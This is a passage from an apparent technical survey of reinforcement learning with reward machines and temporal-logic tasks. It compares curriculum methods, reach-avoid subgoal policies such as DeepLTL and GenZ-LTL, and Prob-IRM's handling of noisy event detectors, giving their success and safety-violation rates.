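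The reward machine enters this process in two places. The agent learns its policy on product states, so it can tell whether it already has the key. The machine also improves the estimate $\hat J$, which the program has to calculate from episodes on the *old* distribution:

$$\hat J(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{i,t}\, r_{i,t+1}$$

Ordinarily, the weight $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of the episode's whole context under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Koprulu and Topcu calculate it from only the parts of the context that can affect the machine's current transition. Suppose the new distribution makes an episode's first door position 1.5 times as likely and its second door position half as likely. The ordinary weight for every reward in that episode is $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. But the second door's position doesn't affect whether the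 agent gets through the first door, so Koprulu and Topcu give the reward for getting through the first door a weight of 1.5.

An expert has to work out which parts of the context matter for each transition, including transitions to the failure state. For example, before the agent has the key, touching either the second wall or the second door leads to failure, so the second door's position doesn't matter yet.

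Leaving out parts of the context makes the estimate less noisy but can bias it. For example, the agent can earn the reward for the second door only after getting through the first. If the estimate for that reward leaves out the first door's position, it doesn't fall as it should when the new distribution puts the first door somewhere harder.

Koprulu and Topcu tested the method in the two-door grid and with two simulated robots that had to visit flags in a given order. They also tested a version without the special weights, a version that trained only on target layouts, and four methods that did not use the reward machine.

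| Method | Two doors | Swimmer | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced, with machine-based weights | learned quickly, then seemed to get stuck on finding the goal | 100% success in the median run | succeeded in every run |
| Self-paced, with ordinary weights | overcame this last difficulty | no more than 20% in the median run | failed in one run |
| Product states, target layouts only | good early on, then fell behind | 100% in the median run | failed |
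| Methods without the machine | failed | failed | failed |

The machine state mattered most, since every method without it failed. A curriculum made little difference for the swimmer but was necessary for the cheetah. In the two-door grid, curricula with machine-based weights also reached the target distribution sooner and varied less from run to run. Koprulu and Topcu report that variance fell by up to four orders of magnitude, although the largest difference in their table is a factor of about 80.

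The two-door machine has an absorbing failure state, which the agent enters if it hits a wall or reaches the second door without the key. The robots' machines have no failure state. The results include returns and success rates but not the number of wall hits, so they don't show whether the curriculum reduced accidents.

After an initial period at 0, $\alpha$ is proportional to the agent's average return, but stays at 0 if that average is negative. In the cheetah task, where the agent received a small penalty for using its joints, this kept some curricula from ever reaching the target. A large penalty for entering a rejecting state could do the same, because an agent that fails often early in training would have a negative average return.

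### Scoring a pair by how often the agent solves it

Another approach is to generate many pairs of task and layout, let the agent try each one, and train on those with the highest scores. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) scores each layout by its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score includes $p$ because the agent needs some successes to learn from, and $1-p$ because it needs room to improve.

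The table compares this score with two alternatives for a task with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting. Regret is again the agent's loss relative to the best policy, measured here over one episode on one pair.

| Pair | Success rate $p$ | Failure rate $1-p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but the agent always fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
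| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Impossible pairs and mastered pairs both have a learnability of 0, so the program correctly drops them, since the agent has nothing to learn from either. Scoring pairs by failure rate alone would give impossible pairs the highest score. Rutherford and colleagues found that this score worked well when they sampled only solvable layouts, and poorly when they didn't.

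However, a pair that is possible but still too hard also scores 0. Hazards make this more likely. In the four CraftWorld rooms with lava, a random walk completed BATTER in about 0.4% of attempts, so ten attempts would all fail 96% of the time and the pair would look impossible. The program therefore has to retest pairs that score 0 as the agent improves.

Learnability also doesn't depend on how the agent fails. A layout where the agent runs out of time in half its attempts scores 0.25, and so does one where it falls into lava in half of them. Since 0.25 is the highest possible score, a curriculum based on learnability will select layouts where the agent has an accident in half its attempts.

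Rutherford and colleagues limit the score to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. In the slippery office, the optimal policy breaks a decoration one time in five, so the layout would still score $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ after the agent had nothing left to learn.

In their algorithm, the agent typically tries 5,000 random layouts, and the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent trains for a while on a mixture of these and new random layouts, then the program selects again. They compared this method with random sampling and with methods that select layouts by estimated regret. The tests covered robot navigation with one robot and with several, Minigrid mazes, and a set of varied grid tasks. They measured robustness by each agent's success rate on the solvable layouts where it did worst. Selecting by learnability was the most robust method in the single-robot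 and both grid domains, and had the highest success rates with several robots. With a single robot, all methods had similar average success rates, so the gain was mainly on difficult layouts. None of these tasks used a reward machine, and the main results don't count collisions.

### Estimating regret

True regret would distinguish an impossible pair from one the agent merely hasn't solved, but calculating it requires the optimal policy. A common substitute, MaxMC, replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved on that layout, $R_{\max}$. The score is $R_{\max} - V(o_t)$ averaged over the episode, where $V(o_t)$ is the agent's estimate of its future return at step $t$. If the agent has never solved a pair, $R_{\max}$ is 0, so MaxMC can't distinguish the two cases either.

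Rutherford and colleagues found that MaxMC scores on 2,500 navigation layouts did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. They suspect that the agent estimates its returns poorly because it sees little of its surroundings. Discounting may also contribute, because $V$ is discounted and $R_{\max}$ is not, so a mastered layout can keep a positive score. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a solution of 100 steps, a perfectly accurate $V$ averages about 0.63, which leaves a score of 0.37.

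### Changing task and layout together

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues nevertheless use MaxMC in ATLAS, their method for choosing tasks and layouts together, and it works well there. ATLAS never checks during training whether a pair is solvable. It keeps up to 50,000 pairs with high scores, and the agent trains only on those. New pairs come from two sources:

- **Random sampling.** The agent tries a random pair without learning from it, and the pair enters the collection if its score is high enough.
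- **Mutation.** The program makes 7 to 10 random changes to a pair the agent has just trained on. It can add rooms, move objects or replace doors, and it can also add, remove or change a step in the reward machine.

If an episode ends with the agent partway through a task, a mutation can also turn the machine state the agent reached into the accepting state. The new pair is solvable because the agent has just solved it. This change applies only to such episodes, so these pairs were rare in the collection.

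A single policy has to handle all these tasks, so it receives an encoding of the whole reward machine and its current state. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained each version for about 4.2 billion steps with five random seeds and tested it on 150 problems they designed by hand. When they sampled tasks and layouts independently, an agent trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Agents trained with ATLAS did far better, with or without mutation, and solvable pairs eventually made up nearly all of the collection. Mutation sped up early learning and worked even when every initial pair had one room, one object and a one-step task.

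When task steps came only from objects in the layout, random sampling caught up with ATLAS, solving about 91.6% of the test problems. ATLAS improved by only 1 to 3% over its results with independent sampling. Most of its advantage therefore came from filtering out impossible task-layout pairs, and a designer who can generate mostly solvable pairs may not need ATLAS.

Performance fell by about 40% when the program made one mutation at a time instead of 7 to 10, and it also fell significantly when the program could mutate only the task or only the layout. In a separate test without mutation, tasks with alternative routes to acceptance lowered solve rates by about 35%.

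### Doors that must stay locked

The machines in these experiments have an accepting state but no rejecting state, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues didn't measure safety. But some of the test problems do contain environment dead-ends. For example, the last step of a task might be to stand in front of a locked green door, in a layout that has only one. If the agent unlocks that door earlier, the agent can never finish the task, but the machine stays in its current state and the episode continues until it reaches 512 steps.

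The agents did much worse on problems of this kind. One test layout has two rooms, a locked green door and four tasks. Agents trained with ATLAS solved three of the tasks in at least 98% of attempts, but solved the fourth, "never unlock", in only 30% to 38%.

A further experiment suggests why. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues limited the encoding of the reward machine so that it gave the policy only the steps next to the current machine state. The agent did almost as well as with the full encoding, which suggests that the original policy wasn't using information about later steps either. A policy that ignores later steps has no basis for leaving a door locked when one of those steps requires it.

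## Subgoals that say what to reach and what to avoid

A task can forbid an event at one stage and require it at the next. Suppose the agent must reach A without touching B, and then reach B. B can't be a dead-end for the whole task, because the agent must eventually reach it. But a policy given only its current target may pass through B on the way to A. The subgoal therefore has to include both the labels to reach and the labels to avoid until then. An agent trained on many such reach-avoid subgoals can combine them to attempt tasks it hasn't trained on.

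### From a formula to reach and avoid sets

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for conditions on a sequence of labels. It combines "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) with operators about time. Three of them are enough here:

- F φ ("eventually") means that φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") means that φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before it.

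The example task is ¬B U (A ∧ F B). Standard software can translate such formulas into automata, and the automaton for this task has four states. The table gives the next state for each label.

| State | What it records | {} | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | A not reached yet | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_R$ | $q_A$ |
| $q_1$ | A reached | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_A$ | $q_A$ |

$q_A$ and $q_R$ are the accepting and rejecting states. The last column covers the case where A and B share a cell. An agent that steps on that cell completes the task at once, because the formula forbids B only *before* the step on which the agent reaches A. To rule this out, a designer can write ¬B U (A ∧ ¬B ∧ F B), which sends {A, B} to $q_R$ instead.

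LTL can also describe tasks that never end. For example, the formula G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬yellow means that the agent must keep visiting blue and green forever and never touch yellow. For such tasks, the translation produces a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite sequence of labels if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often. In the A-then-B automaton, the run stays in $q_A$ forever, so this condition amounts to ordinary acceptance.

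A program finds the subgoals by searching the automaton for paths to acceptance. In $q_0$, the agent has to reach {A} or {A, B} and avoid {B}. In $q_1$, it has to reach {B} or {A, B} and has nothing to avoid. The label {B} moves from the avoid set to the reach set when the agent gets to A.

### Safety rules apart from goal order

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits a task into two parts. The safety part lists what must never happen, such as hitting an obstacle, and the liveness property gives the subgoals and their order. The framework also uses event propositions for things outside the agent's control, such as a phone call that cancels an errand.

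The agent learns one option for each subgoal. In the gridworld experiments, it receives a penalty of 1 for every step and another 1,000 for hitting an obstacle. An option's training episode ends only when the agent reaches the subgoal. The option therefore learns a short route around the obstacles, regardless of which task will use it.

A second stage plans the order of the options. Each subgoal must correspond to a single state of the environment, so the planner knows where each option will end. Without discounting or outside events, the value of running option $o$ from state $s$ when the automaton is in state $f$ is

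$$Q(f, s, o) = R_o(s) + V(f', s_o).$$

$R_o(s)$ is the total reward the option collects on its way, $s_o$ is the state where it ends, $f'$ is the automaton state after that subgoal, and $V$ is the value of the best option from there.

Suppose a parent has to either buy groceries or pick up a child, and then go home. The shop is 5 steps away and the school is 4. Home is 2 steps from the shop and 8 from the school. Choosing the nearest subgoal sends the parent to the school, for a total of 12 steps. The planner adds up both legs and chooses the shop, for a total of 7 steps.

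For a new task with the same subgoals, the planner only has to repeat this calculation on a new automaton. In the experiments, it found a good plan in 10 to 50 rounds of updates without any new steps in the environment. A version that learned the order by Q-learning took about 50 to 250 rounds. A greedy version that always chose the next subgoal that was easiest to reach needed no updates, but it found worse routes in tasks that offered a choice.

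Araki and colleagues tested four tasks in a delivery gridworld and with two simulated robot arms. Their method learned much faster than Q-learning for reward machines. But its options received a reward for each subgoal, while the reward machine gave a reward only at the end, and they acknowledge that rewarding every transition would probably have removed the difference. With the simpler arm, the reward machine eventually did better because its policy could swing through one subgoal towards the next. Only the gridworld had obstacles, and they reported total reward but not violations.

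The split between safety and order doesn't fit the A-then-B task. Araki and colleagues train each option independently of the agent's progress through the task, so reaching a subgoal can't change the safety rules, but in this task reaching A lifts the ban on B. In their workaround, the designer gives each affected subgoal a "safety twin", a second proposition that is true in the same place but belongs to the safety part. The safety part then needs its own automaton, with one state for before A and another for after A, and the agent has to learn each option for both states. This handles the example, but the agent has to retrain its options for a new safety rule, though not for a new order of goals.

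Under this guarantee, finishing the task also takes priority over safety. Never finishing has an infinite cost, which is worse than the finite cost of a violation, so the optimal policy crosses B if every route to A does. Araki and colleagues suggest that ending the episode at a violation would reverse the priority. But with a cost of 1 per step, an agent with no safe route would still prefer a single cost of 1,001 to walking around forever, so the designer would also have to change the step cost.

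### One policy for whole sequences

The safety rules can change at every stage if the policy receives them as an input. DeepLTL, a method that Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, introduced, turns each path through the automaton into a sequence of reach and avoid sets,

$$\sigma = \big((A_1^+, A_1^-),\, (A_2^+, A_2^-),\, \dots\big).$$

At stage $i$, the agent has to produce a label in $A_i^+$ before any label in $A_i^-$. For the path $q_0, q_1, q_A$, the sequence is "reach {A}, avoid {B}", followed by "reach {B} or {A, B}, avoid nothing". The policy chooses an action based on the environment state and the whole sequence. A recurrent neural network processes the sequence from the last stage to the first, so that the earliest stages have more influence on the next action.

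Training uses random sequences instead of formulas. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence, −1 for producing a forbidden label, and 0 otherwise. Completing the sequence or producing a forbidden label ends the episode. Since the agent would rarely complete long sequences at first, it trains on a curriculum with fixed stages. The first stage generally has single targets with nothing to avoid, and later stages add steps and forbidden labels. The agent moves on when it does well enough on the current stage, so the curriculum doesn't need a score such as learnability to select each task.

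For a new formula, a program lists the sequences that lead to acceptance, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value. The estimate includes the −1 for violations, so safety affects the choice of route. For example, if the agent may go to green or yellow but must never touch blue, it should go to yellow when blue lies in front of green.

The basic definition of the avoid set is too strict because it includes every label that leads to an automaton state other than the next one on the chosen path. For the path above, the avoid set contains {A, B}, although this label completes the task immediately. Jackermeier and Abate therefore keep a label in the avoid set only if producing it would lower the agent's expected value by at least a fixed threshold.

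As in the slippery office, a robot may still take risks when the penalty is fixed. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.998, it would accept a risk of up to about 8% of an accident at step 100 to take a 200-step route instead of a safe 300-step one.

In tasks that never end, a higher discount factor doesn't always help. Jackermeier and Abate give an example with two actions. The first always leads to acceptance every second step, while the second has a 99% chance of leading to acceptance every step and a 1% chance of permanent failure. The second action scores higher under their objective for any discount factor above about 0.01, because it collects rewards twice as often when it succeeds. The first would score higher if only visits to accepting states were discounted, not the steps between them. They chose ordinary discounting because they also wanted the agent to finish quickly.

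### One subgoal at a time

The number of possible subgoal sequences grows very quickly with their length. Twelve letters allow 132 subgoals of the form "reach one letter, avoid another", about 17,000 sequences of two such subgoals, and about 40 billion sequences of five. An agent can train on only a tiny share of the long ones. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method that gives the policy only the current subgoal and replaces it when the automaton changes state.

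This also allows much simpler observations. In a letter grid, once the subgoal is fixed, the agent only needs to know whether to reach, avoid or ignore each cell, so the program replaces each letter with one of three values. In the A-then-B task, B's cell is marked "avoid" until the agent reaches A, and then "reach". For a robot that measures its distance to each colour in every direction, the program merges all forbidden colours by keeping the shortest distance to any of them in each direction. Without this step, a direct encoding of the subgoal for 12 letters would need $12 + 2^{12} = 4{,}108$ bits. The simplification works only if the agent senses all the propositions in essentially the same way. An agent trained on colours couldn't use it to obey a new speed limit.

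GenZ-LTL also treats the avoid set as a constraint instead of giving a penalty of −1. At each step, a signal $h$ is 1 if the agent has produced a forbidden label and −1 otherwise. $V_h(s)$ is the highest value that $h$ will reach from state $s$ under the current policy, so it is negative only if the agent never violates the subgoal. The goal of training is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, V_r(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \in S_f] - V_h(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \notin S_f] \,\big] \quad \text{subject to } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ for every starting state } s \in S_f.$$

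$V_r$ is the usual discounted return, with a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal. $S_f$ is the set of states from which some policy can avoid a violation forever. Inside this set, the agent may pursue reward only with policies that stay safe. Outside it, the agent only tries to limit the violation. In the example with the two routes, this rules out the risky route, however small the risk. In practice, the agent doesn't know $S_f$ and has to learn $V_h$ and the constraint's weight with neural networks, so the trained policy can still make mistakes.

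During training, the program picks subgoals at random, without a curriculum. When the agent completes one, it gets another and continues from where it is. A violation ends the episode. For a new formula, the agent looks up the subgoals available in the current automaton state and chooses the one with the best combination of expected reward and safety.

Some subgoals are impossible in a given layout, and the agent can't tell in advance. In GenZ-LTL, Guo and colleagues therefore set a time limit for each subgoal, based on the longest time a subgoal took at the end of training. In one test, the agent had to reach either magenta or a place where blue and green overlap, without touching yellow first. Blue and green were closer but didn't overlap. Agents trained with the other methods got stuck there, while the GenZ-LTL agent dropped that subgoal after the time limit and went to magenta.

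### Success and violation rates

Both papers use LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid where each of 12 letters appears twice, and ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives among coloured zones. The positions of the letters and zones are random. None of the test formulas appears in training.

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods. LTL2Action uses a neural network to encode the whole formula, while GCRL-LTL trains a policy for each proposition and searches the automaton for a good order. On complex finite tasks, DeepLTL succeeded in 97–100% of episodes in LetterWorld and 90–98% in ZoneEnv, compared with 82–100% and 85–89% for GCRL-LTL and 41–79% and 14–93% for LTL2Action. DeepLTL also needed fewer steps than both in these two environments. However, the main results don't separate violations from timeouts.

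Guo and colleagues do report violations. They tested 16 formulas, eight from the DeepLTL paper and eight that were longer or had more restrictions. They also included RAD-embeddings, which encodes the whole automaton.

An agent can't irreversibly violate seven of the 16 formulas. For example, under F(a ∧ (¬b U c)), an agent that touches b before c can go back to a and start again. The last column of the table therefore averages the published violation rates over only the other nine formulas.

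| Method | Success, DeepLTL's eight tasks | Success, eight harder tasks | Violations, nine tasks that can fail for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| GCRL-LTL | 88% | 67% | about 7% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 76% | 7% |
| DeepLTL | 89% | 82% | 4% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 97% | 0.6% |

One of the ZoneEnv tasks has the same pattern as the A-then-B example. The robot must reach green before it touches blue, then go to yellow, and also visit blue at some point. GenZ-LTL completed it in 99% of episodes and broke the rule in 1%. DeepLTL completed it in 89% and broke the rule in 4%.

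DeepLTL's success rates in LetterWorld are lower in Guo and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, at only 81–91% on the four tasks that both papers use. The main reason seems to be that Guo and colleagues made every agent take its most probable action, while Jackermeier and Abate let DeepLTL choose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities. An agent without randomness can walk in circles until time runs out. When Guo and colleagues restored the randomness, DeepLTL succeeded more often but also violated more rules, while GenZ-LTL performed about the same. Much of GenZ-LTL's advantage in LetterWorld therefore comes from getting stuck less often, and the difference in safety is clearer in ZoneEnv.

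The difference in safety is largest in tasks that never end, which Guo and colleagues tested with episodes ten times as long as in training. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL violated the rules in 13–39% of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 3–7%. Even 7% is high for a robot meant to patrol indefinitely, because if the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one violation rises to about 52% over ten such episodes.

They also varied the tasks in other ways:

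- **Longer tasks.** GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate with up to 12 targets in a row, while DeepLTL's fell as the sequences became longer than those it had trained on.
- **New colours.** With 6 to 10 colours instead of the 4 in training, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 91–94% of episodes and violated the rules in 2–3%. The other methods can't handle new colours without retraining, because each colour has its own fixed code in their input.
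- **A harder robot.** Both methods trained again with a four-legged robot that could fall over. GenZ-LTL succeeded in about 94% of episodes on the eight ZoneEnv tasks and DeepLTL in about 4%.

All these rates describe policies trained for 15 million steps, and neither paper's main results include violations during training. GenZ-LTL's constraint applies to the policy the agent is trying to learn, so it doesn't stop the agent from touching forbidden zones before it has learned to avoid them.

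### When the nearest A is a trap

An agent that knows only its current subgoal can walk into the same kind of trap as the storeroom that held the nearest hide. Suppose the task is to reach A without touching B, and then reach B without touching C, written ¬B U (A ∧ (¬C U B)). Two cells are marked A, and the nearer one is 3 steps away, inside a ring of C cells. The agent may cross the ring on its way in, because C isn't forbidden yet. Once it reaches A, C becomes forbidden and it can't get out. The other A is 8 steps away, and B is 4 steps beyond it with no C in between.

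The table compares the two choices under each method's own objective. The GenZ-LTL values include only the reward for the current subgoal. The discount factor is 0.94, as in LetterWorld. The Logical Options Framework values are for a B that is 6 steps from the nearer A, across one C cell.

| Method | Value of the nearer A | Value of the farther A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | $0.94^2 \approx 0.88$ | $0.94^7 \approx 0.65$ | nearer |
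| DeepLTL | 0 | $0.94^{11} \approx 0.51$ | farther |
| Logical Options Framework | $-3 - 6 - 1{,}000 = -1{,}009$ | $-8 - 4 = -12$ | farther |

With GenZ-LTL, the agent walks into the ring. A well-trained agent then breaks no rule, because it can stand still, but it never completes the task. The time limit doesn't help, because reaching B is the only subgoal left. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving subgoals greedily can miss a solution. They suggest trying the possible sequences of subgoals one after another if the agent can start again in the same layout. That wouldn't help here, because both routes have the same sequence, A and then B. As with the two hides, the designer would have to give the two A cells different names.

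The Logical Options Framework requires different names anyway, since each subgoal must be a single state. It also needs the safety twins, because the rule about C changes when the agent reaches A.

DeepLTL can distinguish the two cells without extra names because its value estimate depends on the agent's position and the whole sequence. But it has to learn to do so from training layouts that contain similar traps. A policy may not use the later steps even when it is given them. The ATLAS agents received the whole reward machine and still seemed to ignore what came after the next step.

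In the experiments, looking ahead seems to shorten the route only when the sequence resembles those the agent has practised. On the four ZoneEnv tasks from the DeepLTL paper, DeepLTL, which looks ahead, averaged 220 steps in successful runs, against 255 for GenZ-LTL. On the four harder tasks, with longer sequences than it had trained on, it averaged 505 steps against 409. Guo and colleagues add that an agent often can't see the later targets yet. When they hid half of the environment, GenZ-LTL still did better than DeepLTL.

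These comparisons don't show that looking ahead makes an agent less safe, because GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL in three ways. It uses one subgoal at a time, a constraint instead of a penalty, and simplified observations. Guo and colleagues removed the simplified observations in one experiment, and the agent was still safer than DeepLTL. They didn't test an agent that combines the constraint with a view of the next two subgoals, which might avoid the trap and keep the violation rate low. Traps like the ring are probably rare in random layouts, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would fall into one in a building with many of them.

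If more training is possible, a designer can give each task its own policy. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues) does this for tasks written as reward machines. The agent estimates in advance how close it is to making each proposition true or false, and combines these estimates into extra rewards for the new machine. It then trains a policy on the product states for that machine. Such a policy can learn that B can't be reached from the nearer A, because the agent has tried. However, the agent has to practise every new task, and may have accidents while it does.

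## When the event detector is wrong

All the methods so far treat the labelling function as reliable. A robot that uses a camera to look for broken decorations will sometimes miss one and sometimes report one that isn't there. A false report of a forbidden event is especially harmful because the rejecting state is absorbing, so a single false report puts the machine there permanently.

### One false alarm is enough

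Suppose the agent is on a decoration in 1% of its steps, and its detector is right 95% of the time whether or not a decoration is there. In 10,000 steps, the detector raises 95 alarms during the 100 steps on decorations and 495 during the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

If the machine trusts every alarm and the false-alarm rate is 5% per step, a safe 100-step episode avoids rejection with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so the machine wrongly rejects about 99% of such episodes. If rejection ends the episode, every step carries a 5% risk of termination that the agent can't learn to avoid. To wrongly reject only 5% of safe 100-step episodes, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step.

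The detector also misses 5 of every 100 hazards. If the environment doesn't end the episode by itself, the machine stays in $u_1$ after a missed decoration and still gives a reward of 1 when the coffee arrives. When the misses are random, a route across a decoration earns that reward only one time in twenty. But if the detector always misses, say, glass vases, the agent has no reason to avoid them.

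A machine that reacts only to events that are more likely than not would ignore every alarm in this example, because an alarm raises the probability of a decoration only to 16%. The machine would never reject anything, which prevents false rejections but also misses every real decoration.

### From sensor readings to beliefs

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that keeps these probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no. In October 2026, Parać and colleagues extended it to continuous environments and larger experiments.

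In the basic version, each proposition has its own sensor. The sensor's sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when the event occurs, and its specificity is the probability of silence when it doesn't. If the event has prior probability $p$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}.$$

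The prior comes from how often the proposition occurs in the environment. In an office with coffee machines in two of its 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, the chance that coffee is present is 65% when the sensor detects it and 0.02% when it doesn't. Each label in the trace becomes a list of such probabilities.

### Learning a machine from uncertain traces

Prob-IRM samples 10 ordinary traces from each uncertain one, drawing each event at random according to its probability. It passes these to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest sum of its length and a penalty for each example it gets wrong. It can therefore leave a trace unexplained if explaining it would add more to the machine's length than the penalty, whereas a learner that assumes no noise has to explain every trace.

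Suppose the agent delivers coffee safely, but the decoration detector gives one false alarm with a belief of 16%. On average, between eight and nine of the 10 samples contain no decoration and look like ordinary successes. The other one or two show a success after a broken decoration, which contradicts the rejecting edge. ILASP can still keep the edge, with a small penalty for those samples.

An example's weight depends on the number of identical samples, divided by the number of examples with the same outcome (goal, dead-end or incomplete). When Parac and colleagues removed this division in the coffee task, the first machines contained only the edges to the rejecting state, because a random agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee. With the division, the agents learned faster and more consistently.

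Later in training, the imbalance can reverse, because an agent that has learned to avoid decorations produces few dead-end traces. The learner could wrongly treat those few as noise. Prob-IRM therefore also generates examples from its current machine, including paths to $u_R$, and gives them a quarter of the weight of sampled traces. In the hardest task with moving balls, these extra examples made learning much faster.

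### A belief in place of a machine state

Since the agent can't be sure of the labels, it can't be sure of the machine state either. It keeps a probability $\tilde u_t(u)$ for each state $u$ and updates it after every step:

$$\tilde u_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\,L} P(L)\, \tilde u_t(u)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u'].$$

$P(L)$ is the probability of the whole label $L$, and the last factor is 1 if $L$ takes the machine from $u$ to $u'$ and 0 otherwise. After the coffee alarm above, the belief is about 0.35 in $u_0$ and 0.65 in $u_1$. The policy receives these probabilities along with the environment state.

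A decoration alarm with a belief of 16% now moves only 16% of the probability to $u_R$, but no label can move it back, so the errors still add up. After four false alarms, the belief in rejection is just over 0.5, and Prob-IRM ends an episode when the combined belief in $u_A$ and $u_R$ reaches 0.5. With the 95% detector, about 74% of safe 100-step episodes contain at least four false alarms, so Prob-IRM would still end most of them early.

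The belief would be about right for an agent that steps on decorations 1% of the time, since such an agent would break at least one in 63% of its 100-step episodes. But the prior doesn't change as the agent learns to avoid decorations, so the belief increasingly overstates the risk.

Parac and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the agent counts the same evidence more than once. If the agent stays at the coffee machine and receives the same uncertain reading three times, its belief in $u_1$ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. This had little practical effect in their experiments. An earlier method avoids the problem by using a recurrent network to estimate the belief, but the network needs perfect labels during training.

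### Rewards, shaping and relearning

With a reward of 1 for success, −1 for a dead-end and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for a step is simply the change in belief:

$$\big(\tilde u_{t+1}(u_A) - \tilde u_t(u_A)\big) - \big(\tilde u_{t+1}(u_R) - \tilde u_t(u_R)\big).$$

The 16% alarm costs the agent 0.16 whether or not it broke anything.

Prob-IRM also uses the belief for reward shaping. Each machine state has the potential $\Phi(u) = |U| - d(u)$, where $|U|$ is the number of machine states and $d(u)$ is the smallest number of edges from $u$ to $u_A$. Prob-IRM averages this potential over the belief and uses the average in the usual shaping formula, so uncertain progress earns a partial bonus. In the coffee task, shaping made learning faster and slightly improved the final returns.

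For the rejecting state, $d(u_R)$ is infinite, so in practice Prob-IRM uses a large number instead. If that number were 100, the rejecting state in the four-state coffee machine would have a potential of −96, and one false alarm with a belief of 16% would subtract about 16 from the agent's reward, far more than the 1 it receives for the delivery. Because the two terminal states have different potentials, the shaping adds a real penalty for failure, and false alarms apply part of that penalty to safe behaviour.

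Prob-IRM also uses the belief to decide when to learn a new machine. At the end of an episode, it calculates the error $-\ln q$, where $q$ is its belief in the outcome that actually occurred. It tries to learn a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical $q$ of about 55%, and a minimum number of episodes has passed since the last attempt. If the agent broke a decoration and the belief in $u_R$ was only 5%, the error is 3.0. If the belief ended an episode while the task was still in progress, $q$ is at most 0.5 and the error is at least 0.69. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better on the examples. After a replacement, the agent relearns its policy from scratch.

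ISA, an earlier method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that assumes its labels are correct, has a convergence guarantee. Prob-IRM loses this guarantee because ILASP may ignore examples. Parac and colleagues construct a case in which Prob-IRM alternates forever between two wrong reward machines, though they consider this unlikely in practice.

### A reliable signal at the end

Prob-IRM assumes that each event's probability depends only on its own sensor's reading, which is wrong if dim light makes all the sensors fail together. That probability must also be known, which in the basic version requires knowing the sensor's accuracy and the event's prior probability.

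The most important assumption is that the agent always knows whether the episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this signal. The learner can then recognise that the detector missed a hazard, because the episode ends in failure even though no hazard was reported. A robot that works without the supervisor can't check for missed hazards this way.

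If breaking a decoration always ends the episode, then an episode that continues proves that the agent hasn't broken one, but Prob-IRM's belief update ignores this evidence. A designer could reset the belief in $u_A$ and $u_R$ to 0 after every step that doesn't end the episode, and rescale the rest, so that false alarms don't accumulate. Prob-IRM would have to calculate its error before the reset, or it would lose evidence that the machine itself is wrong.

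### What the experiments tested

The 2026 experiments cover three office tasks, which an agent can fail by breaking a decoration, and three WaterWorld tasks, which have no forbidden colour. The office agents trained on five sets of ten random maps, and the WaterWorld agents used five random seeds. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives:

- a handwritten machine, used with the same kind of belief;
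- ISA, the noise-free method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which trusts its labels;
- a recurrent neural network that remembers past readings and has no machine.

The experiments use a sensor confidence of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. At 0.8, 80% of alarms are correct, but the sensor is still right on about 99.5% of steps because only two of the 108 cells have coffee machines.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
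|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (can fail) | matched the handwritten machine, but took longer | good without noise, much worse with it | never succeeded consistently |
| Coffee and mail (can fail) | close to the handwritten machine | good without noise, even worse with it than on coffee | failed |
| Visit A, B, C, D (can fail) | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 because of one difficult seed | failed with noise | failed |
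| Red, green, blue in order | close to the handwritten machine | good without noise, much worse with it | learned much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | matched the handwritten machine, equally fast | worse with noise | slower, but solved it |
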